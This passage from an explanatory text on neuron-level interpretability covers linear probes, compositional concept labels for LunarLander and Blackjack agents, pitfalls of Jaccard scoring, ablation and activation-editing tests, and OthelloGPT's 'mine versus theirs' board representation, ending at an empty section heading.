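where a₁ to aₙ are the activations, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The network itself doesn't change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique and found that a network's own categories become easier to separate this way in deeper layers. Probes can also predict quantities. *LPASS* (2025) gives the example of predicting the number of lines in a piece of code.

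The weights define a direction, meaning a particular mixture of units. A probe can succeed even when no single unit matches the concept. Suppose neuron A adds up coins and walls, while neuron B responds only to walls:

```
              A    B    A − B
coin only     1    0      1
wall only     1    1      0
both          2    1      1
neither       0    0      0
```

A probe with weights of 1 and −1 finds the coin every time, so the layer has all the information needed to detect coins. A search over single units does much worse, because no neuron matches the coin exactly. Neuron A is active in three of the four states, two of which contain a coin, so its J is 0.67. Neuron B's J is 0.33.

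The units with the largest probe weights are not necessarily "coin units". Neuron B's weight is as large as A's, yet B doesn't respond to coins at all. The probe uses it only to cancel out the effect of walls.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the two approaches on image networks. They treated a single unit as a probe with only one nonzero weight, then allowed more units. On average, mixtures recognised concepts better than the best single unit, and up to four times as well for some colours. When the task was to mark the pixels showing a concept, performance peaked with about 8 units for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Many units contributed to several concepts.

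This is consistent with the rotation experiment, because single units can match concepts much better than random mixtures do and still fall short of mixtures trained for the purpose. A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from the layer, as researchers have shown for many chess concepts in AlphaZero, whereas a high Jaccard score shows that one unit's activity follows the concept, which gives researchers a specific unit to switch off.

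### Neurons in LunarLander and Blackjack agents

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang, Huang and Zuo, applies the method of Mu and Andreas to agents. It mainly studies deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future reward from each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. One plays LunarLander and another Blackjack. Each has three layers of 64 units, few enough for a researcher to examine every neuron in a layer.

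Concepts are easier to define in Blackjack than in LunarLander. A Blackjack state consists of the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player has a usable ace (one that can count as 11 without going over 21), so a concept such as "the total is 17" is either true or false in each state. Apart from the two leg contacts, a LunarLander state consists of continuous numbers for position, speed, angle and rotation, so someone has to choose the height at which the lander counts as "high".

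In the revised version of the paper, the agent's value function decides. The method divides each continuous variable into K = 4 intervals and places the cuts where the agent's estimate of future reward changes most. The usual formula for this is variance reduction:

gain = Var(V) − Σₖ (nₖ/n) Var(Vₖ),

where Var(V) is the variance of the value estimates over all n states, and Var(Vₖ) is their variance over the nₖ states in interval k. A good set of cuts leaves little variation inside each interval. Suppose four states, ordered from low to high, have values of 100, 100, 20 and 20. Their variance is 1,600. A cut in the middle leaves no variation on either side, so the gain is the full 1,600. A cut after the first state gives a gain of only 533.

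This makes the concepts less arbitrary than hand-picked ones, but a little less human. The search can describe a neuron only by using boundaries where the agent's overall value estimate changes noticeably. If a neuron switches on at a height where that estimate barely changes, no formula will fit it well.

The rest follows Mu and Andreas, with some changes. Jiang and colleagues sampled 10,000 states for each game and counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above 0. They left out neurons active in no more than 5% of states. The beam search kept ten formulas at a time and allowed up to five concepts in each. LunarLander has 26 basic concepts, made up of four intervals for each of six continuous variables and one concept for each of the two legs. These make about 650 million possible formulas, many of them equivalent.

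Some of the matches are very close. In LunarLander, neuron 19 matches "both legs are down" with J = 0.984. Neuron 41 matches a broad formula about being high up or moving fast with J = 0.999, and neuron 9 reaches 0.840. These scores are far above those from photographs, partly because the concepts are exact functions of the same few numbers that the network receives. The Blackjack matches are easier to check by eye:

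| Blackjack neuron | Best formula | J |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 |
| 17 | dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 |
| 6 | total is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 |
| 13 | total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 |
| 60 | 20 or 21 without a usable ace, against a dealer's 10 | 0.60 |

Neuron 28 is a convincing example. The usual advice to Blackjack players is to stand on almost any hand of 17 or more, and the network seems to have learned the same threshold.

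Even a good match can have the wrong label. The formula for neuron 13 uses five totals, which is the maximum. If the neuron is also active on totals of 4 and 5, the formula can't include all seven, and the search would drop 4 and 5 because they are the rarest. The neuron labelled "6 to 10" may therefore respond to any total of 10 or less.

Neuron 19 has a different problem, because a lander usually has both legs on the ground or neither, so "both legs are down" and "at least one leg is down" agree in nearly every state. Suppose both legs are down in 3,000 of the sampled states and exactly one is down in 50. A neuron that was active whenever at least one leg was down would still match "both legs are down" at 3,000/3,050, or 0.984, which is neuron 19's actual score. An earlier version of the paper, which used hand-picked intervals, labelled neuron 19 "left leg OR right leg". Looking only at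 states with exactly one leg down, however few there are, would settle which label fits.

Jiang and colleagues also found weaker matches in wider networks. Wider networks may spread each concept over more neurons, so that no single neuron matches it well. But J also depends on how often a neuron is active. If neurons in wider networks are active less often, that alone could lower their scores.

### When a concept is almost always true

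A neuron that is active in 9,500 of 10,000 LunarLander states would score J = 0.95 against a concept that is true in all of them, such as "the craft has two legs", because the intersection is 9,500 and the union is 10,000. That is higher than the score of Blackjack neuron 28, although the label carries no information.

Unrelated concepts can score nearly as well. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they use Jaccard similarity to ask whether two bird species tend to live on the same islands, since two common species will share many islands by chance. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that if two unrelated things are present with probabilities p and q, the expected similarity is

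E[J] = pq / (p + q − pq).

The chance level therefore rises steeply with how common the two things are:

| Share of states where the unit is active | J for an always-true concept | Expected J for an unrelated, equally common concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Network Dissection largely avoids this problem because it sets each unit's threshold so that the unit is active at only 0.5% of locations. A threshold of 0 doesn't limit how often a unit is active. Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons that were rarely active, but not those that were nearly always active.

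Broad labels had already been a problem in earlier work. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, again with a threshold of 0. The best formula for unit 473 required the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Almost any pair of sentences meets these conditions. The formula scored 0.586, higher than the 0.465 for a neuron that clearly responded to the word "nobody", yet Mu and Andreas marked unit 473 as "unclear".

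La Rosa and colleagues found the same pattern when they split each channel's activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. The lowest range had the highest average score, 0.27, against 0.09 for the highest range. But the lowest range's labels were mostly like "black OR blue OR grey", which covers part of almost any photograph. When they ran the search on untrained networks, every range received labels like these.

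Neuron 41's score of 0.999 means that the neuron and its formula disagree in at most ten of the 10,000 states. Whether that is impressive depends on how often the neuron is inactive, which Jiang and colleagues don't report. If it is inactive in 500 states, the formula must identify nearly all of them, and the label is excellent. But if it is inactive in only ten, a label that is always true would also score 0.999. This is a real concern because "high up or moving fast" could easily cover most of a descent. The highest band starts at 0.91 in the paper's text but at 1.37 in its table of intervals, and the lower figure would add to the concern by making the formula even broader.

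A simple check is to calculate J again, this time comparing the states where the neuron is inactive with the states where the formula is false. This second score would be about 0.98 in the case with 500 inactive states, and 0 for the always-true label in the case with ten.

The rules of Blackjack allow a rough estimate of how an always-active neuron would score. If every card rank is equally likely, about 12% of opening hands total 9, 10 or 11, so neuron 6's formula, "not 9, 10 or 11", is true of about 88% of them. A neuron that was active on every opening hand would therefore score 0.88 against that formula, almost the same as neuron 6's 0.89. About 35% of opening hands total 17 to 21, so an always-active neuron would score only 0.35 against neuron 28's formula, far below neuron 28's 0.92. These shares would change somewhat once the agent starts drawing cards, but not enough to close a gap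 that large.

Another remedy is to use a different score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a correct concept's labels, or doubling their number, and checking that the score fell. Jaccard similarity passed both tests, but the doubling test can't be run on a concept present in more than half of the inputs, so the result doesn't show that Jaccard is reliable for very broad formulas. Correlation also passed, and it was the best at picking out the right concept for units whose role was already known. It also doesn't reward an always-true label, because a label that never varies can't rise and fall with the neuron's activation.

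### Changing the state to test a label

Jiang and colleagues tested their labels by editing states. In one LunarLander state, the craft was to the right of the landing pad, neuron 5 had an activation of 4.00, and the agent fired its left engine. When they moved the craft to the left of the pad, which made the neuron's formula false, the activation fell to −4.48 and the agent fired its main engine instead. In Blackjack, changing the player's total from 20 to 14 lowered neuron 28's activation from 2.04 to −1.03, and the agent switched from sticking to hitting.

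Changing only one thing in the state is a better test of what a neuron responds to than ordinary play. The best example is neuron 17, whose label concerns the dealer's card. With the player's total fixed at 15, changing the dealer's card from 9 to 5 made the neuron inactive, as the label predicts. More examples per neuron would strengthen the evidence.

But Jiang and colleagues also conclude from the changed actions that the concepts "genuinely capture the network's decision-making logic". The experiment can't support this for any particular neuron, because a new total enters the network at the first layer and can change every unit after it. Any competent player hits on 14 against a dealer's 9 and sticks on 20, so the action would probably have changed even if neuron 28 had played no part.

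Mu and Andreas did something similar with a network that compares two sentences. One unit was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it pushed the network towards the answer "contradiction". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered "contradiction". This shows that a label can help people predict a network's mistakes, but the new words also reached every other unit and may have changed the answer through them. Mu and Andreas warn against treating such labels as proof of what causes the network's answers.

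The published numbers allow a rough estimate of neuron 28's contribution. Each unit of its activation adds 0.371 to the estimated reward for sticking and 0.157 to the estimate for hitting. At an activation of 2.04, it therefore raises the estimate for sticking by about 0.44 more than the estimate for hitting. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. On a total of 20 with no usable ace, twelve of the thirteen card ranks lose immediately, so hitting is worth −0.85 at best, while sticking has a positive expected reward. If the network's estimates are roughly right, the gap between the two actions is more than 0.85, about twice what neuron 28 contributes. Switching off neuron 28 without changing the cards would then probably not change the agent's choice.

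## Testing whether a unit's label is true

Editing a Blackjack hand can't reveal what any one unit contributed to the agent's action, but other tests can. From weakest to strongest, the main tests of a label are:

| Test | What the researcher does | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | uses the label to predict the unit's activation on new inputs | a label that is too broad, too narrow or true of only one sample |
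| Input editing | changes one thing in the state and reads the activation | a label for something that merely accompanies the real trigger |
| Ablation | removes the unit's contribution and watches the agent | a well-labelled unit that the agent doesn't use |
| Swapping | gives the unit the activation it has in a different state | a unit that affects behaviour in a way the label doesn't predict |

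Passing a stronger test doesn't make up for failing a weaker one. For example, if a unit labelled "coin" actually responds to walls, the label is wrong even if the agent relies heavily on the unit.

### Predicting activations

The label "coin" predicts that a unit will be active when there is a coin and inactive otherwise. Researchers compare such predictions with the unit's real activity using several scores:

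- **Recall** is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. It is low when the label is too narrow.
- **Precision** is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit. It is low when the label is too broad.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.
- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that a random activating input fits the label better than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half.
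- **R²** is the share of the variation in activation that the predictions account for. With a for the activations and p for the predictions, R² = 1 − Σ(a − p)² / Σ(a − mean of a)². For the best straight-line prediction, it equals the correlation squared.

In these definitions, the unit's activity is the ground truth and the label is the prediction. Researchers who think of the unit as a coin detector reverse these roles, which swaps precision and recall.

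The scores can disagree wildly when a concept is rare. Suppose an invented unit responds only to gold keys. A sample of 10,000 frames includes 100 with a key, 10 of them gold, and someone labels the unit "key":

| Score | Value for "key" |
|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.995 |
| Accuracy (share of frames where label and unit agree) | 0.991 |
| Correlation | 0.31 |
| F1 | 0.18 |
| Precision | 0.10 |
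| R² | 0.10 |

Recall is perfect because every activating frame contains a key, but the label wrongly predicts activation in 90 of the 100 frames with keys. AUC and accuracy are also high because most frames have no key and leave the unit inactive, and almost any label for something rare would correctly predict inactivity in those frames.

### Which scores catch a bad label

In the tests from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, deleting half of a correct concept's labels makes it too narrow, and doubling their number makes it too broad. The percentages below are the shares of real units whose score noticeably fell:

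| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only correlation, Jaccard similarity, F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC (a measure related to AUC that suits rare concepts better) passed every version of the test. Cosine similarity still has a weakness, because it depends heavily on a unit's average activation. Most of the failures were due to rarity. When simulated units were active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall detected the overly broad label.

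The last row of the table matters most for existing work, because OpenAI scored its descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons on a mixture of top and random excerpts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored 0.8 or more. For each one, the study tested sentences containing words that fitted the description and searched a large body of text for anything else that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the matching phrases left the neuron inactive. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the text that activated the neuron didn't match the description. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another.

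They also explain why a description with so many errors can still score highly. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five top excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random ones will include such an excerpt only about 0.5% of the time, so the mistake almost never lowers the score.

Researchers can fix this by building test cases from the label, but they may then miss other things that activate the unit. Someone testing "coin" might build fifty levels with coins and fifty without, never include a saw, and so not find out whether the unit also responds to saws. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* warns that, for this reason, tests using generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow. It's safer to test inputs that fit the label and also search for inputs that activate the unit but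 don't fit the label, as Huang and colleagues did.

The test inputs should also be separate from the ones used to find the label, because a long search through possible labels turns up some that match only by chance. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives limits on how much a label's score can drop on new inputs, and gives a procedure that returns a set of possible labels with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. If the set for neuron 19 in LunarLander contained both "both legs are down" and "at least one leg is down", the researcher would know that the sample wasn't enough to choose between them. These guarantees usually assume independent inputs, but each frame of a game depends heavily on the one before it.

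### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Several studies have tested whether people can predict a unit's response after seeing examples. The first, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), used a task much like Colin and colleagues', in which people chose which of two new photographs strongly activated a channel. They did better with real photographs as references than with feature visualisations.

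*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) gave 323 crowd workers and two experts a harder task. They saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different region covered, and had to choose the one that would still activate the unit strongly. This requires knowing which part of the image matters, whereas in the earlier task people could succeed by noticing that two photographs looked similar. Feature visualisations helped, but no more than real images did.

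A larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), found that units in bigger networks were no more predictable. Because that study cost about $12,000, Klindt and colleagues replaced human participants with a program that measures image similarity. The program's choices matched human ones only moderately, with an AUC of up to 0.71 in early layers (0.5 is chance). Its predictions were less accurate for images that activated a unit less extremely. People may therefore also find a unit's ordinary activations harder to predict than its extreme ones.

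In all these experiments, participants saw examples instead of a written label. Success shows that people can recognise the pattern, but two people might describe it differently, and both could be wrong. Success on one unit also does not guarantee success on another, as Geirhos and colleagues proved for feature visualisations.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested written labels with human raters and found that the raters made mistakes about 13% of the time. At that error rate, most positive ratings for a rare concept would be wrong. If 10 images out of 10,000 contain a lizard, using one rater per image would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others. Combining several ratings per image and concentrating on the most informative images reduced the problem and cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. When the concept is part of a game's state, code can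 read it directly, which avoids rater errors.

### Switching a unit off

To find out whether the agent uses a unit, researchers usually ablate it, and they have to decide what value to put in place of its activation. Suppose a coin unit has an activation of 8 in the 5% of frames with a coin and 0 in the rest:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0 in every frame. Frames without coins don't change at all.
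- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average, 0.4. This removes most of the signal from coin frames but adds a faint false signal to all the others.
- **Resampling ablation** copies the activation from a randomly chosen frame. The unit then has realistic values that no longer depend on the current frame, so it will sometimes signal a coin where there is none.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a fourth method, which replaces the unit's activation with the constant that keeps the network's performance as high as possible.

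Setting a unit's activation to zero (zero ablation) can disrupt a network more than setting it to its average (mean ablation). If a unit's activation normally stays between 7 and 9, later units have been trained with an input of about 8, so setting it to 0 disrupts them even if the unit carries no useful information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation more disruptive than mean ablation in language models for a similar reason. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found mean ablation more disruptive in an image network. Researchers should therefore check a unit's usual range before choosing a replacement value, and test whether their conclusion holds with a different value.

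Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. Take two matching inputs that differ only in the concept, such as the same frame with and without a coin. If a is the unit's activation on the current input, a′ its activation on the other one, and m the midpoint between them, then setting the activation to v is a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′).

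A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes its information about the coin, and −1 gives it the value it would have had without the coin. If a unit's activation is 8 with the coin and 2 without it, zero ablation is a dose of −1.67, which pushes the activation below its value without the coin. If the unit's average is 3, mean ablation is a dose of −0.67. Two researchers could report different effects for the same unit because they changed it by different amounts.

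Redundancy can make an important unit look useless. Suppose an agent goes right whenever coin unit A or coin unit B is active. Ablating either one changes nothing while the other is still active, so only ablating both reveals that the agent depends on them. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) suggests a warning sign that is easy to compute: a correlation above 0.7 between any unit outside the chosen set and one inside it.

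Later parts of a network can also appear to compensate for a removed component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after researchers removed one of a language model's attention layers (which move information between words), another layer had a larger effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) pointed out that this makes ablation results hard to interpret, since a component whose removal doesn't change the output could be irrelevant, or it could be important but fully compensated for.

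Ahmad and colleagues argue that later units can appear to compensate for an ablated unit without anything switching on. Suppose a coin unit adds 5 to an agent's score for going right and also activates a later unit that subtracts 2. Ablating the coin unit removes both effects, so the score falls by 3 rather than 5. The later unit has stopped opposing the coin unit, which can look like compensation. They tested this by changing important neurons by different amounts in four language models. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of these opposed the neuron. This is good evidence against the idea that such components stay idle until something breaks. However, most of it comes from a single task, judging whether statements are true, and the components were a selected group that promoted or suppressed words related to truth.

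### Setting an activation by hand

Swapping a unit's activation for the one it has on another input tests a more specific prediction than ablation does. If a unit represents the year in the sentence "The year after 2023 is", giving it the activation it has for 2000 should make the model answer 2001. A different wrong answer would show only that the unit has some effect. Huang and colleagues ran such swaps on groups of GPT-2 XL neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions. On most tasks, swapping these neurons worked no better than swapping randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations followed the concept closely did much better, so the poor results were at least partly due to the descriptions. Even with these neurons, the predicted change required swapping hundreds of them, and no swap of a single neuron produced it.

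Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest that single neurons can matter much more than this. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they gave one neuron the activation it had on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and the model's average preference for the correct answer fell by 53%. In each of the other three models, doing the same to a pair of neurons reduced it by 54% to 57%. But the models still preferred the correct answer on average, so a test that counted only changed answers, as Huang and colleagues' did, could have missed much of the effect. An agent's action can also stay the same while its probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, so researchers should record both the action and its probability.

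Researchers also set activations to values they choose, for instance by making a coin unit active in an empty corridor to see whether the agent approaches the spot. They have made such edits in CoinRun and maze-solving agents. A positive result shows that the unit's activity is enough to change behaviour, whereas ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

Large edits can combine activations that are individually normal into a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyses this risk in detail. In a simplified version of its proof, the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur naturally. Copying the first neuron's value from the first state into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the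 centre and so outside the circle.

That may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But suppose a later unit computes ReLU(A + B − 1.5) and makes the agent jump. Inside the circle, A + B never exceeds 1.41, so this unit is never active in ordinary play. At (1, 1) its activation is 0.5 and the agent jumps. A researcher who had labelled neuron A "jump when there is a coin" would take this as confirmation, although the later unit never causes a jump in a real game. Grant and colleagues found that three popular kinds of intervention all pushed real networks outside their usual range, and noted that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Leaving the usual range doesn't invalidate a result, but it's a reason to repeat the experiment with smaller edits and see whether the effect shrinks smoothly.

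Editing weights lets researchers remove one of a unit's effects and keep the others. If a coin unit feeds both the policy and the value function, setting only its connection to the policy to zero tests whether it influences actions directly, without changing the value estimate. A channel uses the same weights at every position, so a weight edit affects all of them. To remove the signal at one position, researchers have to edit the activation there. A weight edit also lasts until someone reverses it, while an activation edit can last for a single step.

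### Selective units and important units

It would be convenient if the units with the clearest labels were also the most important. Morcos and colleagues tested this on image networks, using an index of how strongly a unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ₂ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 8 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.6. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from ablating a unit, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network for small photographs the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading.

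Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a channel that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms, both places with beds. With 200 test images per class, the 23-point drop means about 46 more mistakes, which seems too many to be chance, even for the worst-affected of 365 classes. Across units, removing a more selective one tended to cause a larger drop on its worst-affected class.

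Ablating a chess unit that matters only when the king is in check may have little effect on an agent's average accuracy, even if the unit is essential in those positions. Researchers should therefore measure the effect of ablation separately in states where the label applies and states where it doesn't, because the two effects should differ if the label is correct.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need selective units. Because redundancy can make ablation results misleading, they instead added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. One network became 2.5 times less selective with no loss of accuracy, and lost only about 2% when selectivity was reduced almost to zero. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Encouraging selectivity made networks perform worse. They checked whether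 the selectivity had moved into mixtures of units and found that it had not.

This shows that a network can work without selective units, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. Earlier ablation studies also gave conflicting results. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites one in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial, even though removing them one at a time had not.

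Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked a large image network through training. Class selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell in all but the last part of the network. Suppressing it from the start harmed the final network, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. In the finished network, removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones, except in the last part. Some clearly labelled units may therefore be left over from early training.

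All of this work concerns units that prefer whole classes, such as cats. Morcos and colleagues explicitly left open whether the results apply to units for simpler features. In an agent, the closest equivalent of a class is an action, so the results bear more directly on a unit that is active whenever the agent moves left than on one that responds to coins.

### Precautions for agents

Experiments on agents need extra care because nearby frames resemble one another and each action affects what follows.

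Researchers should split data into search and test sets by episode, so that no episode contributes frames to both. Suppose a search finds a formula that matches a unit only because both follow the background colour of episode 7. If the test set is a random half of all frames, some will come from episode 7 and the formula will still appear to match the unit. To check stability, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* recommends repeating the search on at least five resampled datasets and being suspicious if the chosen sets of neurons have an average Jaccard similarity below 0.7. For an agent, each resample should also consist of whole episodes.

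Every causal test needs a comparison with other units. If ablating a labelled unit lowers an agent's score by 10 points, that means little until the researcher knows the effect of ablating random units from the same layer. It also helps if the comparison units are active about as often as the labelled one, since ablating a unit that is nearly always inactive will rarely do anything. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the ten channels that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random channels had a negligible effect.

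The label should also hold in states the agent would not reach by itself, such as being at the door without the key. Testing it there is safer than forcing an activation to an unusual value, because the network computes all its own activations from a legal state. The network can still respond strangely to states unlike any in its training, so researchers should report results for ordinary and constructed states separately.

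Ablating a unit can affect the next action differently from the whole game. To measure the effect on the next action, a researcher can replay the same recorded states with and without the unit and compare the action probabilities. But small effects can accumulate over a game. If ablation changes the action in 1% of states, a game of 300 steps has about a 95% chance of containing at least one changed action. The game may still end the same way, because many changed actions don't matter and the agent can recover from others.

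Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, show that playing whole games can reveal differences between concepts that probes miss. They trained versions of the chess program Stockfish's neural network without any positions that contained a particular concept, then had each version play 9,000 games against the normal one. Probes could read "bishop pair advantage" (only one player has two bishops) and the equivalent for knights about equally well from the normal network. But removing bishop pair advantages from training lowered playing strength by 21.7 Elo points, while removing the knight equivalent lowered it by 10.0. Removing positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept chosen to be irrelevant, had no clear effect. These results are evidence about training on a concept, not about any single unit, and removing positions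 may also remove other things that occur in them.

The number of games also matters. The bishop version scored 46.9% over 9,000 games, with an uncertainty of about half a percentage point, while an equally strong player would score 50%. With 100 games, the uncertainty would have been about five percentage points, too large to detect the difference.

Finally, researchers should train the agent several times with different random seeds, which set its initial weights and the order of its experience. Leavitt and Morcos used 20 seeds for each setting, and Ranadive and colleagues used 10. If neuron 28 responds to strong Blackjack hands in one network, the same information may be in neuron 3 in another, or spread over several neurons, so researchers have to repeat the whole search for each network. If only one agent in ten has a coin unit, the label may be correct for that agent, but it is weak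 evidence of how agents in general learn to find coins.

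## Rule-detecting neurons in a network trained on Othello

The Blackjack and LunarLander agents receive only a few numbers, so their neurons can follow only fairly simple rules. A network trained on Othello has to infer the whole board from a list of moves, and many of its neurons follow rules about particular lines of squares.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, in any of eight directions, between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. In this row, Black plays on the empty square at the left:

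```
before    .  W  W  B
after     B  B  B  B
```

One move can flip discs along several lines, and a disc near the centre may change colour many times in a game.

OthelloGPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 25 million parameters. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes its best-known version, which was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network receives only the list of moves, with no board, colours or rules, and predicts legal moves instead of playing to win. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because the network still erred only 0.02% of the time on games it hadn't seen when Li and colleagues excluded every game opening with C5, a quarter of the possible games, from the training data.

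### Asking about the wrong colours

Li and colleagues suspected that the network kept track of the board. They trained linear probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes' error rates were at least 20% in every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes (small networks with one hidden layer) had error rates as low as 1.7%. These results suggested that OthelloGPT stored the board in a nonlinear form.

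A few months later, studying a single neuron led to a simpler explanation. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda compared two games that differed only in their last move, which made square C0 a legal next move in the first game and an illegal one in the second. (Letters mark the rows here, and Nanda numbers the columns from 0.) Copying one neuron's activation from the first game into the second restored 75% of C0's score. The neuron was L5N1393, which is neuron 1393 in layer 5, with layers also numbered from 0.

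Nanda then looked at the 30 positions, out of 3,000, that activated this neuron most. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, and others had the reverse. But when Nanda relabelled the discs by whose turn it was, D1 always belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move if it is empty. The network predicts moves for both players, and a rule about "mine" and "theirs" works for both.

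In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) compared two sets of labels for linear probes on the same network. Probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75% accuracy, while probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%.

A little algebra explains the gap. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The colour of a disc depends on both:

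| | Black to move (*t* = 1) | White to move (*t* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (*m* = 1) | black | white |
| Theirs (*m* = −1) | white | black |

Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* separately. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, *am* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The sums for the two black cases add up to 2*c*, and so do the sums for the two white cases. No choice of weights works, because *c* would have to be both positive and negative. A nonlinear probe can combine *m* and *t* in other ways, and Nanda suspects the original nonlinear probes had learned to do this.

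The 75% figure also makes sense. Averaged over a game, about half of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 50% + 25% = 75% of the time.

A human-first search can therefore fail because the researcher describes the concept in the wrong terms. Describing an Othello board in terms of black and white seems obvious, and Nanda and colleagues give this as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Here, a better hypothesis came from one neuron's top-activating examples, and researchers could then use the probes to test it on separate games.

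Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses this information. They added the "mine" direction for a square holding one of the opponent's discs to the activations in every layer, to make the network treat that disc as the current player's. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal if the disc had changed colour. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it.

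Later studies have supported this result. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new networks on Othello and on games with altered rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. Linear probes that classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" worked in all of them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar representations in much smaller versions of OthelloGPT, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* found that seven other language models trained on the game also learned the board layout.

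The usual probes use 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that all of these can be rebuilt from one set of codes for squares, another for their contents, and a rule for combining them. The directions for "C4 is mine" and "C4 is empty" therefore share a part that represents C4.

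### How one neuron updates the board

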